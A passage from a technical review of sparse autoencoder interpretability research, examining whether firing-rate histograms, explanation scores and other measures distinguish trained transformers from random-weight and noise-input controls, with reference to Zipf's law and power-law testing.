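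$$P(\text{fires})=Q(z),\qquad z=-\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}+b}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}}}$$

where $Q(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than $z$ standard deviations above its mean. In other words, $z$ is the latent's threshold in standard deviations. The rate falls quickly as the threshold rises:

| Threshold $z$ | Firing rate |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | $6.2\times10^{-3}$ |
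| 3.0 | $1.35\times10^{-3}$ |
| 3.5 | $2.3\times10^{-4}$ |
| 4.0 | $3.2\times10^{-5}$ |
| 4.5 | $3.4\times10^{-6}$ |

Moving the threshold from 3 to 4 makes the latent fire about 43 times less often, so modest differences between thresholds give a wide histogram of firing rates. If the thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the median firing rate is $2.3\times10^{-4}$, and about 95% of latents have rates between $2.1\times10^{-5}$ and $1.9\times10^{-3}$. The logarithm of $Q$ is nearly a straight line over this range, so the histogram on a logarithmic axis is close to a bell curve, with a slightly longer tail on the left. The roughly log-Gaussian shape in real autoencoders could therefore appear even if there were no features to find.

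The sparsity setting determines the position of this hump. With the same spread of thresholds, an autoencoder with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64 would need an average threshold of about 2.8, while one with 262,144 latents and an L0 of 32 would need about 3.8. This increase of one standard deviation lowers the mean rate 32-fold.

The thresholds must differ for any of this to happen. If the noise varied equally in every direction and all latents had the same bias and encoder length, they would all fire equally often and the histogram would be a single spike. Small irregularities are enough to spread it out. If one latent's direction has a 10% larger standard deviation than another's, and both start from a threshold of 3.5, the first latent fires about three times as often. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random network's activations can too.

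The formula fits ReLU and JumpReLU latents better than TopK ones, because whether a TopK latent fires depends on the values of the other latents. Gao and colleagues note that a TopK autoencoder without an encoder bias behaves like a JumpReLU one whose threshold is set separately for each input so that exactly $k$ latents pass. If that threshold changes little from token to token, the calculation above is a reasonable approximation. It is less reliable if some tokens have much stronger activations than others.

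Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gaussian noise with 768 dimensions, but reported reconstruction error, not firing rates. The error scaled as width to the power of −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 small activations of similar dimension. Doubling the width thus lowered the error by about 3% on noise and 16% on real activations. Reconstruction error can therefore distinguish a trained model from featureless noise even where the shape of the firing-rate histogram may not. The comparison is less informative about random transformers, whose activations still carry structure from the text.

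### The counting floor

A histogram based on $N$ tokens can't show a non-zero rate below $1/N$. Gao and colleagues used 15 million tokens, so their limit is $6.7\times10^{-8}$. If firings are independent, a latent with a true rate $p$ fires about $Np$ times, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{Np}$. At $p=10^{-7}$, there is a 22% chance that it never fires in the sample. A latent with a true rate of $10^{-8}$ is usually missing from the plot, and if it fires once, it appears at nearly seven times its true rate.

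Measuring a firing rate to within 10% takes about 100 firings, so 15 million tokens are enough only for rates above $6.7\times10^{-6}$. The errors are probably larger than this calculation implies, because firings cluster. A latent for Brexit might fire 50 times in one article and never in the next thousand, so those 50 firings provide little more information about its overall rate than one would.

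Training rules can also set a minimum firing rate. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens, which implies a minimum of about $10^{-7}$. They add that the extra training dead latents receive may be too weak to enforce this minimum strictly.

The rule can also affect latents well above that minimum. A latent with a constant rate $p$ has a chance of $e^{-10^7p}$ of staying silent for 10 million tokens after any given firing. Over 40 billion tokens, the length of Gao and colleagues' largest run, a latent at $10^{-6}$ fires about 40,000 times, and about two gaps between firings would be long enough to trigger the rule. A latent at $10^{-7}$ would trigger it more than a thousand times, and one at $2\times10^{-6}$ almost never. The rule could therefore make the left side of the histogram steeper, up to about $10^{-6}$. This calculation doesn't depend on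 the text or the network's weights, so a random network trained with the same rule would have the same minimum.

### Testing for a power law

The ramp from Zipf's law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A straight stretch in a firing-rate histogram is only weak evidence of Zipf-like features, though, because other distributions also look straight over a limited range. For example, the density of a log-normal distribution is a parabola on these axes. If its standard deviation is one power of ten, the slope of the parabola changes by only 0.43 per power of ten, and noise in the counts can easily hide such a gentle bend.

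Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew 100 numbers each from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution. All three samples looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes. They also warn that a straight line can account for most of the variation in a plot even when the data do not follow a power law, so a high $R^2$ does not show that the data follow one.

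Fitting a line to the histogram can give the wrong slope even when the data follow a power law. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman generated a million numbers with a true exponent of 2.5. A straight-line fit gave 2.26 ± 0.02, while the maximum-likelihood estimate, the exponent that makes the data most probable, was 2.500 ± 0.002. This estimate is 1 plus the reciprocal of the average of $\ln(x/x_{\min})$ over all observations above $x_{\min}$, the value from which the power law holds.

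Clauset and colleagues propose a test with three steps:

1. Choose the $x_{\min}$ that brings the data above it closest to the best-fitting power law. The measure of closeness is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.
2. Generate many artificial data sets from the fitted law, fit each one afresh and measure its gap. If no more than 10% of them fit worse than the real data, reject the power law.
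3. Compare the power law with alternatives such as the log-normal, by asking which makes the data more probable and whether the difference could be due to chance.

The second step can rule out a power law but can't confirm one, because another distribution may fit just as well. Of 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws, 17 passed this step. Clauset and colleagues found the power law truly convincing for only one, the word counts in *Moby Dick*. They could rule out the log-normal for only one data set, the sizes of web downloads. Even for *Moby Dick*, their comparison with the log-normal was inconclusive (p = 0.69).

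This test also discards everything below $x_{\min}$, which for *Moby Dick* meant about 84% of the distinct words. For a hump-shaped histogram of firing rates, it would probably discard most of the latents and describe only those that fire most often. The test assumes independent observations, but latents can be near-copies or opposites of one another. Corral and colleagues found in simulations that fits to ranks were unreliable, so the test should use the firing rates themselves rather than a ranked list of latents.

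Slopes from different papers are directly comparable only if the plots use the same axes. The distribution of the *Moby Dick* counts has an exponent of 1.95, but the same data have a slope of about −1.05 on a plot of frequency against rank and −0.95 on a histogram with logarithmic bins.

### Random typing as a control

Linguists have argued over a similar control since the 1950s. In 1957 the psychologist George Miller imagined a monkey hitting keys at random, with each run of letters between two spaces counted as a word. If the monkey hits the space with probability 0.18 and the 26 letters are equally likely, each extra letter multiplies the number of possible words by 26 and makes each word about 32 times less probable. Word frequency therefore falls slightly faster than 1/rank. Perline and Perline (2015), in *Two Universality Properties Associated with the Monkey Model of Zipf's Law*, give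 the exponent of this decline as 1.06, very close to the value for real text. They also prove that with large alphabets the exponent stays near 1 for a wide range of unequal letter probabilities.

Wentian Li made a similar argument for random texts in 1992, and many researchers concluded that they could learn little about language from Zipf's law. A straight line with a slope near −1 is about as likely without language as with it.

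The monkey can also produce a bell curve. A word's probability is the product of its letters' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a normal distribution. Perline and Perline show that if the letters are unequally likely and words have a maximum length, the word probabilities have a log-normal centre and a power-law tail of common words. With a limit of four letters, the most common 100,000 or so of the 475,255 possible words follow the power law and account for 97.4% of the probability. A sample of realistic size would therefore show mainly the power law's straight line, and it would take an enormous sample to reveal the bell curve.

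Latent firing rates might form a hump in the same way. If a latent fires only when several roughly independent conditions hold, such as a certain word appearing in a certain kind of text, its firing rate is roughly the product of their probabilities. The firing rates of many such latents would tend towards a log-normal histogram, whether or not a network had learned the conditions.

Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg (2010), in *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution*, objected that nobody had properly compared the monkey's output with real text. Miller and Li had derived equations for groups of words of the same length, whereas Zipf's law concerns individual words. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg took ten English books and generated many random texts with the same number of words as each. In some texts all letters were equally likely, and in others they had unequal probabilities,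 including some that matched the book's letter frequencies.

The researchers then compared the books with the random texts on the number of distinct words, the mean rank and the standard deviation of the ranks. All three differed by at least 36 standard deviations for every book and every version of the random text. In most versions, the random texts had more distinct words than the books. Their plots also had visible steps, because words of the same length are equally probable when all letters are equally likely. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg acknowledge that they tried only some settings, so a better-tuned random-typing model might fit.

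A distance in standard deviations grows with the length of the text, because chance variation shrinks relative to the total. In one version, the number of distinct words was 147 standard deviations from the random texts for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 389 for *Ulysses*, which is ten times as long. Such a distance therefore doesn't measure how different two distributions look, and the visible mismatches in the plots are better evidence that the differences are large.

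Random typing also produces an approximately straight line with a slope near −1, so such a line does not by itself show anything special about language. But random typing does not reproduce the full distribution of words in a book. Even a perfect fit would not have shown that people write by typing at random, because, as Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg point out, writers choose most words from a vocabulary they already know and do not assemble them letter by letter.

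Likewise, even if a random transformer also gives a broad hump, its histogram may differ from a trained model's in width, the number of very frequent latents, or the share of dead latents. Testing this would require several random networks, to measure how much these quantities vary by chance.

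## Autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights

The most direct control is to randomise the network's weights and train a new autoencoder on its activations for the same inputs. Researchers have done this with models of text, board games and proteins. Latents for individual tokens appear even in random networks, but latents for properties that depend on many tokens, such as the position of a chess piece, mostly require trained weights. None of the studies compares the firing-rate histograms for trained and random networks in its main results, so we can only infer the effect on the histogram from what the latents respond to.

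### A one-layer model with shuffled weights

Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a copy of their one-layer transformer with shuffled weights. The autoencoder had many single-token latents, for tokens such as "span", "file", "nature" and the full stop. Other latents fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of a recognisable kind of text, such as code. Bricken and colleagues could not find sensible interpretations for these latents and concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

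Single-token latents still appear after the shuffling because each vocabulary item has the same vector wherever it occurs, even though the vector is meaningless. An autoencoder can detect the token as long as the context the network mixes in doesn't outweigh the token's own contribution.

The researchers also had Claude, Anthropic's language model, explain each latent and predict its activations on new text. Each latent's score was the rank correlation between its predicted and real activations. The shuffled network's latents had a higher median score than the trained network's.

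To find out why, Bricken and colleagues separated the single-token latents from the rest. They counted a latent as single-token if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 of its strongest examples. The shuffled network had more of these latents, and they fired on the same token even at their weakest activations, which makes them very easy to predict. Among the remaining latents, those from the trained network scored higher than those from the shuffled network, which scored about as well as individual neurons. Individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things.

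Two other tests favoured the trained network, but partly because of how they work. In one, a researcher scored latents by hand on a 14-point scale, without knowing which were latents and which were neurons. Three of the points depend on whether the latent makes sensible next tokens more likely. Latents in the shuffled network can't earn these points, because shuffling also scrambles the output weights. Even a perfect single-token latent there could score at most 11, below the trained network's median of 12. In the other test, Claude had to tell which tokens a latent makes more likely, given only the explanation. The median accuracy was 74% for the trained network and 50% for the shuffled one, whose scrambled output weights meant it was almost bound to score at chance.

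Neither test concerns firing rates, and the histograms that Bricken and colleagues published cover only the trained networks.

### Pythia models with redrawn weights

Heap and colleagues ran a much larger version of the experiment on Pythia, a family of open language models, using five sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders with $k=32$ on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions and was trained on 100 million tokens from RedPajama, a public collection of text.

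At each size, Heap and colleagues compared the trained model with its two redrawn versions, one of which kept the trained embeddings, and with the "step 0" checkpoint from before training. The redrawn models were generally closer to the trained model than the step-0 model was, most clearly in the total size of the latent activations in larger models. They suggest that this is because training changes the scale of the weights and redrawing preserves the new scale. Researchers who compared the trained model only with the step-0 model might therefore mistake a difference in scale for a difference in what the network has learned.

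They then scored 100 randomly chosen latents from each autoencoder with a method called fuzzing:

1. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads passages that make the latent fire strongly and writes an explanation.
2. It then sees other passages with some tokens marked. In some passages the latent fires on the marked tokens, and in others it doesn't.
3. Using the explanation, it judges which passages are marked correctly.

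The score is the chance that a correctly marked passage gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The trained and random models had similar scores at every size, and both scored higher as model size increased. Scores fell with depth in the three smallest models but showed no overall fall in the 1-billion-parameter model. At the largest size, the trained model's scores dropped in the later layers. Scores fell to about chance in the noise-input control, so the method can give a low score when tokens have no consistent vectors.

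Heap and colleagues published the averages as curves, but they also list individual scores for some latents of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The averages below come from 16 latents per network, two from each of eight layers:

| Network | Score, all layers | Score, layers 24 and 28 | Token entropy, layers 0–12 | Token entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
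| Redrawn, trained embeddings kept | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Redrawn, including embeddings | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The overall scores are nearly the same. In the two deepest layers, the random networks score higher, but that comparison uses only four latents per network.

A high score doesn't guarantee a correct explanation either. One latent from a random network has the explanation "Polite expressions of gratitude" and a score of 0.95, but all five of its published examples contain the fragment "cou", as in "couple". Perhaps the judging model could answer correctly without the explanation because the same fragment was marked repeatedly.

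The similarity doesn't seem to depend on the details of the autoencoders. Heap and colleagues found much the same pattern when they trained on a billion tokens, varied the width from 16 to 128 times the number of dimensions, or halved $k$. They also trained deliberately poor autoencoders on the 1-billion-parameter model, with only twice as many latents as dimensions and $k=4$. These reconstructed the activations much worse, but their latents scored about as high as those of normal autoencoders. So the average score is a weak guide both to the quality of an autoencoder and to whether the network has learned anything.

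### Reconstruction and loss recovered

Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and random models. A plausible reason is that a random network's activations depend mostly on the current token, so an autoencoder can reconstruct much of them by storing a typical vector for each token. A trained network's activations carry more information about context, but they also have regularities that an autoencoder can use. Similar explained variance therefore doesn't imply that the two autoencoders have learned similar features.

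Another common measure, loss recovered, makes sense only for the trained model. It tests whether the reconstruction preserves what the model needs to predict the next token. Let $H_{\text{orig}}$ be the model's prediction loss when it runs normally, $H_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and $H_0$ the loss when zeros replace them. Then

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{H_0-H_{\text{SAE}}}{H_0-H_{\text{orig}}}$$

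Suppose a trained model has a loss of 3 normally, 3.8 when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations, and 11 when zeros replace them. The autoencoder recovers 7.2 of the 8 units of loss that zeroing adds, or 90%.

A random model has no loss to recover, because it predicts about as badly as uniform guessing, or worse, whatever activations it uses. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8. If a random model's loss were 10.95 with its original activations, 10.93 with the autoencoder's reconstructions and 10.90 with zeros, the formula would give 60%, even though the zeros improved the predictions. The denominator is close to zero and can have either sign, so the result could be almost any number. For this reason, Heap and colleagues interpret loss recovered only for the trained model.

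### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues suspected that the latents differed in kind even though their scores were similar. To test this, they measured how widely each latent's activity is spread over the vocabulary:

1. Take the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, the same ones used to write its explanation.
2. For each vocabulary item $v$, add up the latent's activation on every occurrence of $v$ in those passages.
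3. Divide by the total, so that the shares $p_v$ add up to 1.
4. Compute the entropy, $-\sum_v p_v\ln p_v$.

A latent that fires only on the token "small" has an entropy of 0. A latent whose activity is split among three tokens in shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 has an entropy of 1.01, and one whose activity is spread evenly over 40 tokens has an entropy of 3.69. The published values are mostly well below 1 even for latents that fire on many different tokens, so Heap and colleagues probably rescaled them, but the comparisons between networks still hold.

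Token entropy rises with depth in the trained model but stays low at all depths in the random models (see the last two columns of the table above). One would expect this if the early layers of a trained model mostly represent the current token and later layers combine it with others. A random network also mixes tokens, but training has not made the mixtures useful, and each token's own vector remains in the residual stream.

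High entropy alone does not indicate learning, since the latents with consistently high entropy came from the noise control, where they fired on scattered tokens for no apparent reason. Unlike the controls, the trained model has some latents with both high entropy and a good explanation. One in layer 20 fires on parts of surnames, including those of Lena Dunham and Angelina Jolie, with an entropy of 0.64 and a score of 0.90. Another, in layer 16, fires on numbers in European street addresses, with an entropy of 0.41 and a score of 0.96.

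In the random models, latents that fire on more varied tokens tend to be harder to explain. Among the 32 listed latents from the two redrawn networks, the two with the highest entropies, 0.37 and 0.35, have explanation scores of only 0.66 and 0.62. By contrast, one latent in the last layer examined fires on the ampersand and has a perfect score.

Token entropy uses only the strongest activations, so a latent that fires strongly on one token and weakly on hundreds of others can still have an entropy near 0. A firing rate counts every non-zero activation, so low token entropy doesn't prove that a latent's firing rate equals the frequency of one token. The shuffled one-layer network gives better evidence on this point, because Bricken and colleagues also checked the weak activations.

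### Single-token latents and the similar scores

Single-token latents may explain the similar scores that Heap and colleagues report. An explanation such as "fires on the word *vegetables*" is easy to write and test, so a network with many single-token latents will score well. A trained network has more latents that respond to subtler things, which are harder to describe in a sentence. Its average score may then be no higher, or even lower, although its latents are more interesting.

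The evidence supports this reply. In the one-layer experiment, the shuffled network's advantage disappeared when single-token latents were excluded, and in Pythia the random networks' best-explained latents tend to be those with the lowest entropy. But the score still fails to separate the networks, and the reply only explains why. A researcher who knows only that an autoencoder's latents have an average score of 0.87 can't tell whether the network was trained.

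Heap and colleagues later described their result more narrowly. In an early version of the paper, they wrote that autoencoders might provide limited insight into the computations a model has learned. In the final version, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, they claim that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders have captured what training adds. They explicitly do not claim that autoencoders fail to capture it. They recommend that researchers routinely include random networks as a baseline and develop measures of how abstract a latent is.

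They also point out that they tested one family of models, one collection of text and one model for writing explanations. They leave open whether random weights only preserve the sparse structure of the input or add to it.

### Chess and Othello

In an experiment with board games, autoencoders did clearly better on transformers with trained weights than on ones with random weights. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small transformers that predict the next move from a list of earlier moves. One had trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random but legal games of Othello. Neither was given the board position, but earlier work had shown that each represents it internally. Researchers can therefore list properties that a good autoencoder ought to find, such as "there is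 a knight on f3", which they can't do for text.

Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders on layer 6 of each transformer and of a copy with random weights, and measured two things:

- **Coverage** takes each property in turn and finds the latent that best detects it. The detection score, F1, is high only if the latent fires on most positions that have the property and on few that don't. Coverage is the average over all properties.
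- **Board reconstruction** first finds latents that indicate a property with at least 95% precision in 1,000 games. It then uses them to fill in the boards of another 1,000 games, and measures how accurate the result is.

The table shows the best result for each method. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained directly to predict the board from the activations, so its result indicates how much information about the board the activations contain.

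| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Even the random network's modest coverage probably reflects little information about the board. In Othello, about half the squares are filled on average, so a given square holds a disc of a particular colour about a quarter of the time. A latent that fired on every position would have an F1 score of about 0.4 for such a property, which is higher than the random network's 0.27. In chess, a piece of a particular type and colour is on a given square at most 4% of the time on average, so the same latent would score at most about 0.08.

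The contrast with text is probably due mainly to the measure. In fuzzing, a latent can score well for any pattern that a language model can describe, so a latent for one word gets a perfect score. Coverage and board reconstruction measure only how well latents capture the position of the pieces, which depends on the whole game so far. Karvonen and colleagues note that many latents in their trained networks also reflect surface properties, such as the presence of certain tokens. Those latents might have received high automatic explanation scores in both networks.

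The choice of tokens also made the test harder for a random network. The researchers took activations only from the token just before White's move. In a chess transcript, this token is the punctuation after the move number, so it is nearly always the same and contains no information about the position. A latent must therefore use earlier moves to represent anything about the board. In Othello, each token names a square, so the current token identifies where the last disc was placed, but not the state of the rest of the board.

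In ordinary text, by contrast, a single word often reveals much about the topic, and an autoencoder can detect the topic without relying on the network's computation. The board-game result therefore doesn't contradict the one on Pythia. It suggests that a random control is most informative when the property of interest can't be read from the current token. Firing rate is a poor property to test this way, because it is defined for any latent, whatever that latent responds to. The main text of the board-game paper gives L0 values but no firing rates for individual latents.

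### Proteins

Protein language models treat each amino acid in a protein as a token, and there are 20 standard amino acids. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained autoencoders with 10,240 latents on each layer of ESM-2-8M, a small protein language model. As a control, they shuffled the values within each of the model's weight matrices and biases, then trained autoencoders on the shuffled model in the same way.

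Simon and Zou compared the latents with 433 kinds of annotation, such as binding sites and structural motifs, from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. They counted a latent as a match if its F1 score with some annotation exceeded 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. Up to 2,548 latents per layer matched in the trained model, compared with none in the shuffled model. However, the shuffled model had hundreds of latents strongly associated with individual amino acids.

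The trained model had a small advantage because Simon and Zou chose its best autoencoder from 20 per layer and the shuffled model's from six. This advantage is unlikely to explain a difference between thousands and zero. The result closely resembles the one for text, in that latents for single tokens appear without learning but latents for patterns across many tokens do not. It is clearer than the text result because the annotations come from biologists rather than from a language model's description of the latent.

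Random weights still preserve some information about longer sequences. *Diffusion Sequence Models for Enhanced Protein Representation and Generation* (2025) used a randomised ESM-2 model, without an autoencoder, as a baseline for simple classifiers. It notes that similar inputs stay relatively close together after passing through a random transformer. Related proteins have similar sequences, so a classifier can use this closeness to predict some of their properties. The paper therefore treats the random model's performance as a measure of what sequence similarity alone can achieve. An autoencoder trained on a random network might likewise find a latent for a family of very similar proteins or for a much-repeated passage of text.

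Simon and Zou plot how widely each of the trained model's latents fires across proteins, a measure related to its firing rate. They describe no such plot for the shuffled model.

### Firing rates in a random network

The published comparisons all measure what latents respond to, or how well they reconstruct something:

| Study | Random network | Published firing rates |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer text model, shuffled | Histograms for the trained networks only |
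| Heap and colleagues | Pythia, redrawn or untrained | No histogram for either |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Chess and Othello models, random weights | L0 only, in the main text |
| Simon and Zou | Protein model, shuffled | Prevalence across proteins, trained model only |

The autoencoders for the largest Pythia model have 262,144 latents and $k=32$, so the mean firing rate is 0.012% for both the trained and random networks. The missing histograms can therefore differ only in how the rates are spread around that mean.

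Single-token latents that fire on every occurrence of their token would form the Zipf ramp described earlier. Most would be far to the left of the mean, because most vocabulary items are rare. In the made-up vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the rarest item's frequency is about 70 times lower than the mean firing rate. A latent for that item would fire only about 180 times during training on 100 million tokens, so the autoencoder might never learn it. The left end of the ramp could therefore be missing simply because training was short.

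However, single-token latents can't account for the whole histogram, because 32 latents must fire at every position. If each latent fired on only one vocabulary item, 262,144 latents could cover only 8,192 items at 32 latents each. In the made-up vocabulary, the 8,192 most common items make up 84% of the text. On the remaining 16% of tokens, at least some of the active latents would have to be ones that fire on several items.

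Heap and colleagues' examples include latents of this kind. One latent from layer 12 of a random network has an explanation that lists four unrelated nouns: "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog". Common tokens probably have many latents each. The earlier calculation showed that merging several tokens into one latent and splitting one token across many can turn the ramp into a hump. So the random network's histogram may well look like a trained network's, even though none of the latents reflects anything learned.

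Vocabulary size should strongly affect firing rates. The most common amino acid, leucine, makes up about 10% of the residues in proteins, and the rarest of the standard 20, tryptophan, about 1%. A latent that fires on every occurrence of one amino acid would therefore fire on 1% to 10% of tokens. Hundreds of such latents could form a sizeable group at the high-frequency end of the shuffled protein model's histogram. In a text model, only a handful of tokens are that common, so very frequent latents would need another cause.

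Comparing histograms across layers is one way to distinguish a trained network from a random one. Token entropy stays low throughout a random network, which suggests that its histogram changes little from one layer to the next. In a trained network, later layers have more latents that respond to many different tokens. The firing rates of these latents depend on how common the property they detect is, and could be higher or lower than those of single-token latents. A histogram that changes with depth in the trained network but not in the random one would be better evidence of learning than any single histogram. Researchers would still need to check that the number of dead latents doesn't cause the change.

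Researchers could also plot each latent's firing rate against the frequency of the token on which it fires most. Latents that fire on every occurrence of a single token would lie on the diagonal. Those that fire on a token only in certain contexts would lie below it, and those that respond to many tokens could lie above it. Two networks with identical firing-rate histograms could look different on this plot. EleutherAI's matching autoencoders for SmolLM2-135M and its randomly initialised copy would be well suited to this comparison.

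## Noise inputs, scrambled text and small random networks

Randomising the weights removes what a network has learned but leaves the text unchanged. Other controls change the input, and these help to show whether the sparse structure that autoencoders find in random networks comes from the text or from the random layers.

### A new random vector for every token

Heap and colleagues ran a noise control on trained Pythia models in which each token's vector is a new sample from a standard normal distribution. If "cat" appears three times in a passage, the network receives three unrelated vectors.

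The 16 latents listed for the largest model have an average explanation score of 0.49, and none scores above 0.57. Scores near chance were almost inevitable, because the model that writes the explanations sees the words of each passage, but the network received no information about them. No description of the words could predict where a latent fires, so the scores are weak evidence about the trained weights.

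The control is more informative when compared with the redrawn Pythia model with random embeddings, where each vocabulary item keeps the same random vector and the listed latents average 0.87. The two networks also differ in their other weights, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the embeddings, but it suggests that high scores require each token to have a consistent vector, though not a meaningful one.

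The noise also leaves position information intact, because Pythia handles position in its attention layers, not in the embeddings. Three of the 16 listed latents, all from layers 20 and 28, seem to respond to position. All five examples for each of them come from the start of a text window, compared with roughly one in ten of the examples for the other latents. The explanations for these three mention function words and punctuation instead, and score no better than chance. A low score can therefore mean that the explanation missed a real pattern, such as position.

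Token entropy is high at every depth in this control, but no higher than in the later layers of the trained model with normal input. In layers 16 to 28, the listed latents have an average token entropy of 0.52 in both cases. Only the explanation scores distinguish the two groups, at 0.47 for the control and 0.79 for the trained model.

Explained variance was often far lower with Gaussian noise inputs than in the other networks. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because Gaussian noise has the least structure of any distribution with a given mean and variance. The largest model has 4,096 dimensions, and its autoencoder can use 32 of 262,144 latents per token. By a rough calculation, if the latents pointed in random directions, the 32 that best matched a noise vector would each capture about 0.37% of its squared length, or 12% in total. Training can't improve much on this, because the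 noise has no preferred directions. The noise vector also remains in the residual stream at every later layer, since each layer only adds to the stream.

Heap and colleagues do not report firing rates for this control, but the sparsity rule sets the mean at 0.012%, as in the other networks of this size. The rates could not form a Zipf ramp, because no latent can track a token. If the activations stayed roughly Gaussian, the latents would need thresholds of about 3.7 standard deviations to give this mean, and modest differences between thresholds would spread the rates into a hump. A measured histogram would test that prediction and whether a hump can form without text.

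### Preserving sparse structure or adding to it

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the sparse structure in random transformers. The input may already have this structure, and random layers may preserve it. Alternatively, random layers may strengthen it or create it from dense input.

The case for preservation starts from a short derivation. Suppose the activation vectors come from a sparse vector $\mathbf{z}$ of feature strengths, a dictionary $D$ whose columns are the feature directions, and a little Gaussian noise:

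$$\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}+\boldsymbol{\varepsilon},\qquad \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma)$$

Multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}+W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon},\qquad W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\,W\Sigma W^{\top})$$

This has the same form, with $WD$ as the new dictionary. The directions have changed but $\mathbf{z}$ has not, so every feature is active on the same samples as before. If an autoencoder recovered the features perfectly both times, the two firing-rate histograms would be identical.

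A random matrix makes recovery somewhat harder because it increases the overlap between directions. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.06, positive or negative. Multiplying them by a random square matrix raises this to about 0.09, and further layers would keep raising it. A transformer limits this growth because it adds each layer's output to the residual stream instead of replacing the stream.

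Text fits the formula unusually well. At the input to a model like Pythia, each activation vector is one row of the embedding table, so $\mathbf{z}$ has a single 1, for the current token, and zeros everywhere else. This is as sparse as data can be, whether the embeddings are trained or random. The firing rates of these "features" are the token frequencies. Preservation is therefore enough to explain why random transformers have single-token latents and why the noise control has none, since drawing a new vector every time leaves no fixed dictionary to preserve.

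The derivation covers only matrix multiplication, but a transformer also has non-linear steps. To illustrate their effect, Heap and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of three features from a Lomax distribution, with settings that put half the values below 1 and about 1% above 100. They projected the three features into two dimensions and passed the result through a small random network with ReLU units. In a plot of the inputs, the points form one arm for each feature. The outputs also form arms, with fewer points between them, which Heap and colleagues took as a hint that random networks may strengthen sparse structure.

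The arms survive because doubling the input to a ReLU network with no offsets doubles its output. When only one feature is active, the output therefore moves along a fixed line as the feature gets stronger. When two features are active, the output is generally not the sum of the outputs for each alone, so an autoencoder might do better with an extra latent for a common combination. If two independent features are each active on 1% of samples, a latent for the pair would fire on 0.01% of them. Random non-linear layers could therefore add rare latents to a histogram without being trained.

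### Toy data through a random network

Heap and colleagues tested the two explanations more systematically with artificial data from a generator that Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture, an AI safety company, described in a 2022 interim report. The data had 512 planted features in 256 dimensions, with about five active per sample. The network had one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU units and random initial weights. They trained separate autoencoders on four sets of vectors:

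- the toy data;
- the network's outputs for the toy data;
- Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the toy data;
- the network's outputs for that noise.

On the toy data, the autoencoder's directions matched the planted ones almost perfectly over a range of L1 penalties. Nobody knows the true directions in the network's outputs, if there are any, so the measure there was indirect, namely how well an autoencoder can reconstruct the vectors with few active latents.

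Each autoencoder gives one point on a plot of explained variance against sparsity. A stronger L1 penalty reduces the number of active latents but worsens reconstruction, and varying the penalty from 0.001 to 100 traces out a curve of the best available trade-offs. For the toy data, about five active latents per sample could in principle explain nearly all the variance. Gaussian noise in 256 dimensions varies equally in all directions, so near-perfect reconstruction needs around 256 active latents.

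Before passing through the random network, the toy data needed much less latent activity than the noise for the same explained variance. Afterward, it needed only slightly less. Heap and colleagues conclude that the outputs of random networks look fairly sparse almost regardless of the input.

This is evidence that random layers can create apparent sparsity, but explained variance may exaggerate how much. Gaussian noise multiplied by a large random square matrix is still Gaussian, so it contains no sparse features. But the matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others, and half of the directions end up with about 89% of the variance. An autoencoder can then explain most of the variance while ignoring the other half, which improves its curve. The effect is also present in the network that Heap and colleagues used, but it is weaker because the hidden layer is four times as wide as the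 input. A stricter control would compare the outputs with Gaussian noise that has the same covariance. Any remaining advantage would have to come from something other than uneven variance.

Heap and colleagues plotted the curves using several measures of sparsity, including L0. L0 is the closest of these to firing rates, but it gives only their mean, so even the toy experiment doesn't show the shape of the firing-rate histogram.

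### Word vectors

They next asked whether real word vectors have sparse structure of their own. They used GloVe, a public set of 400,000 word vectors computed from how often words appear near each other, in versions with 50 to 300 dimensions. They also describe tests on Pythia's embedding tables but plot only the GloVe results.

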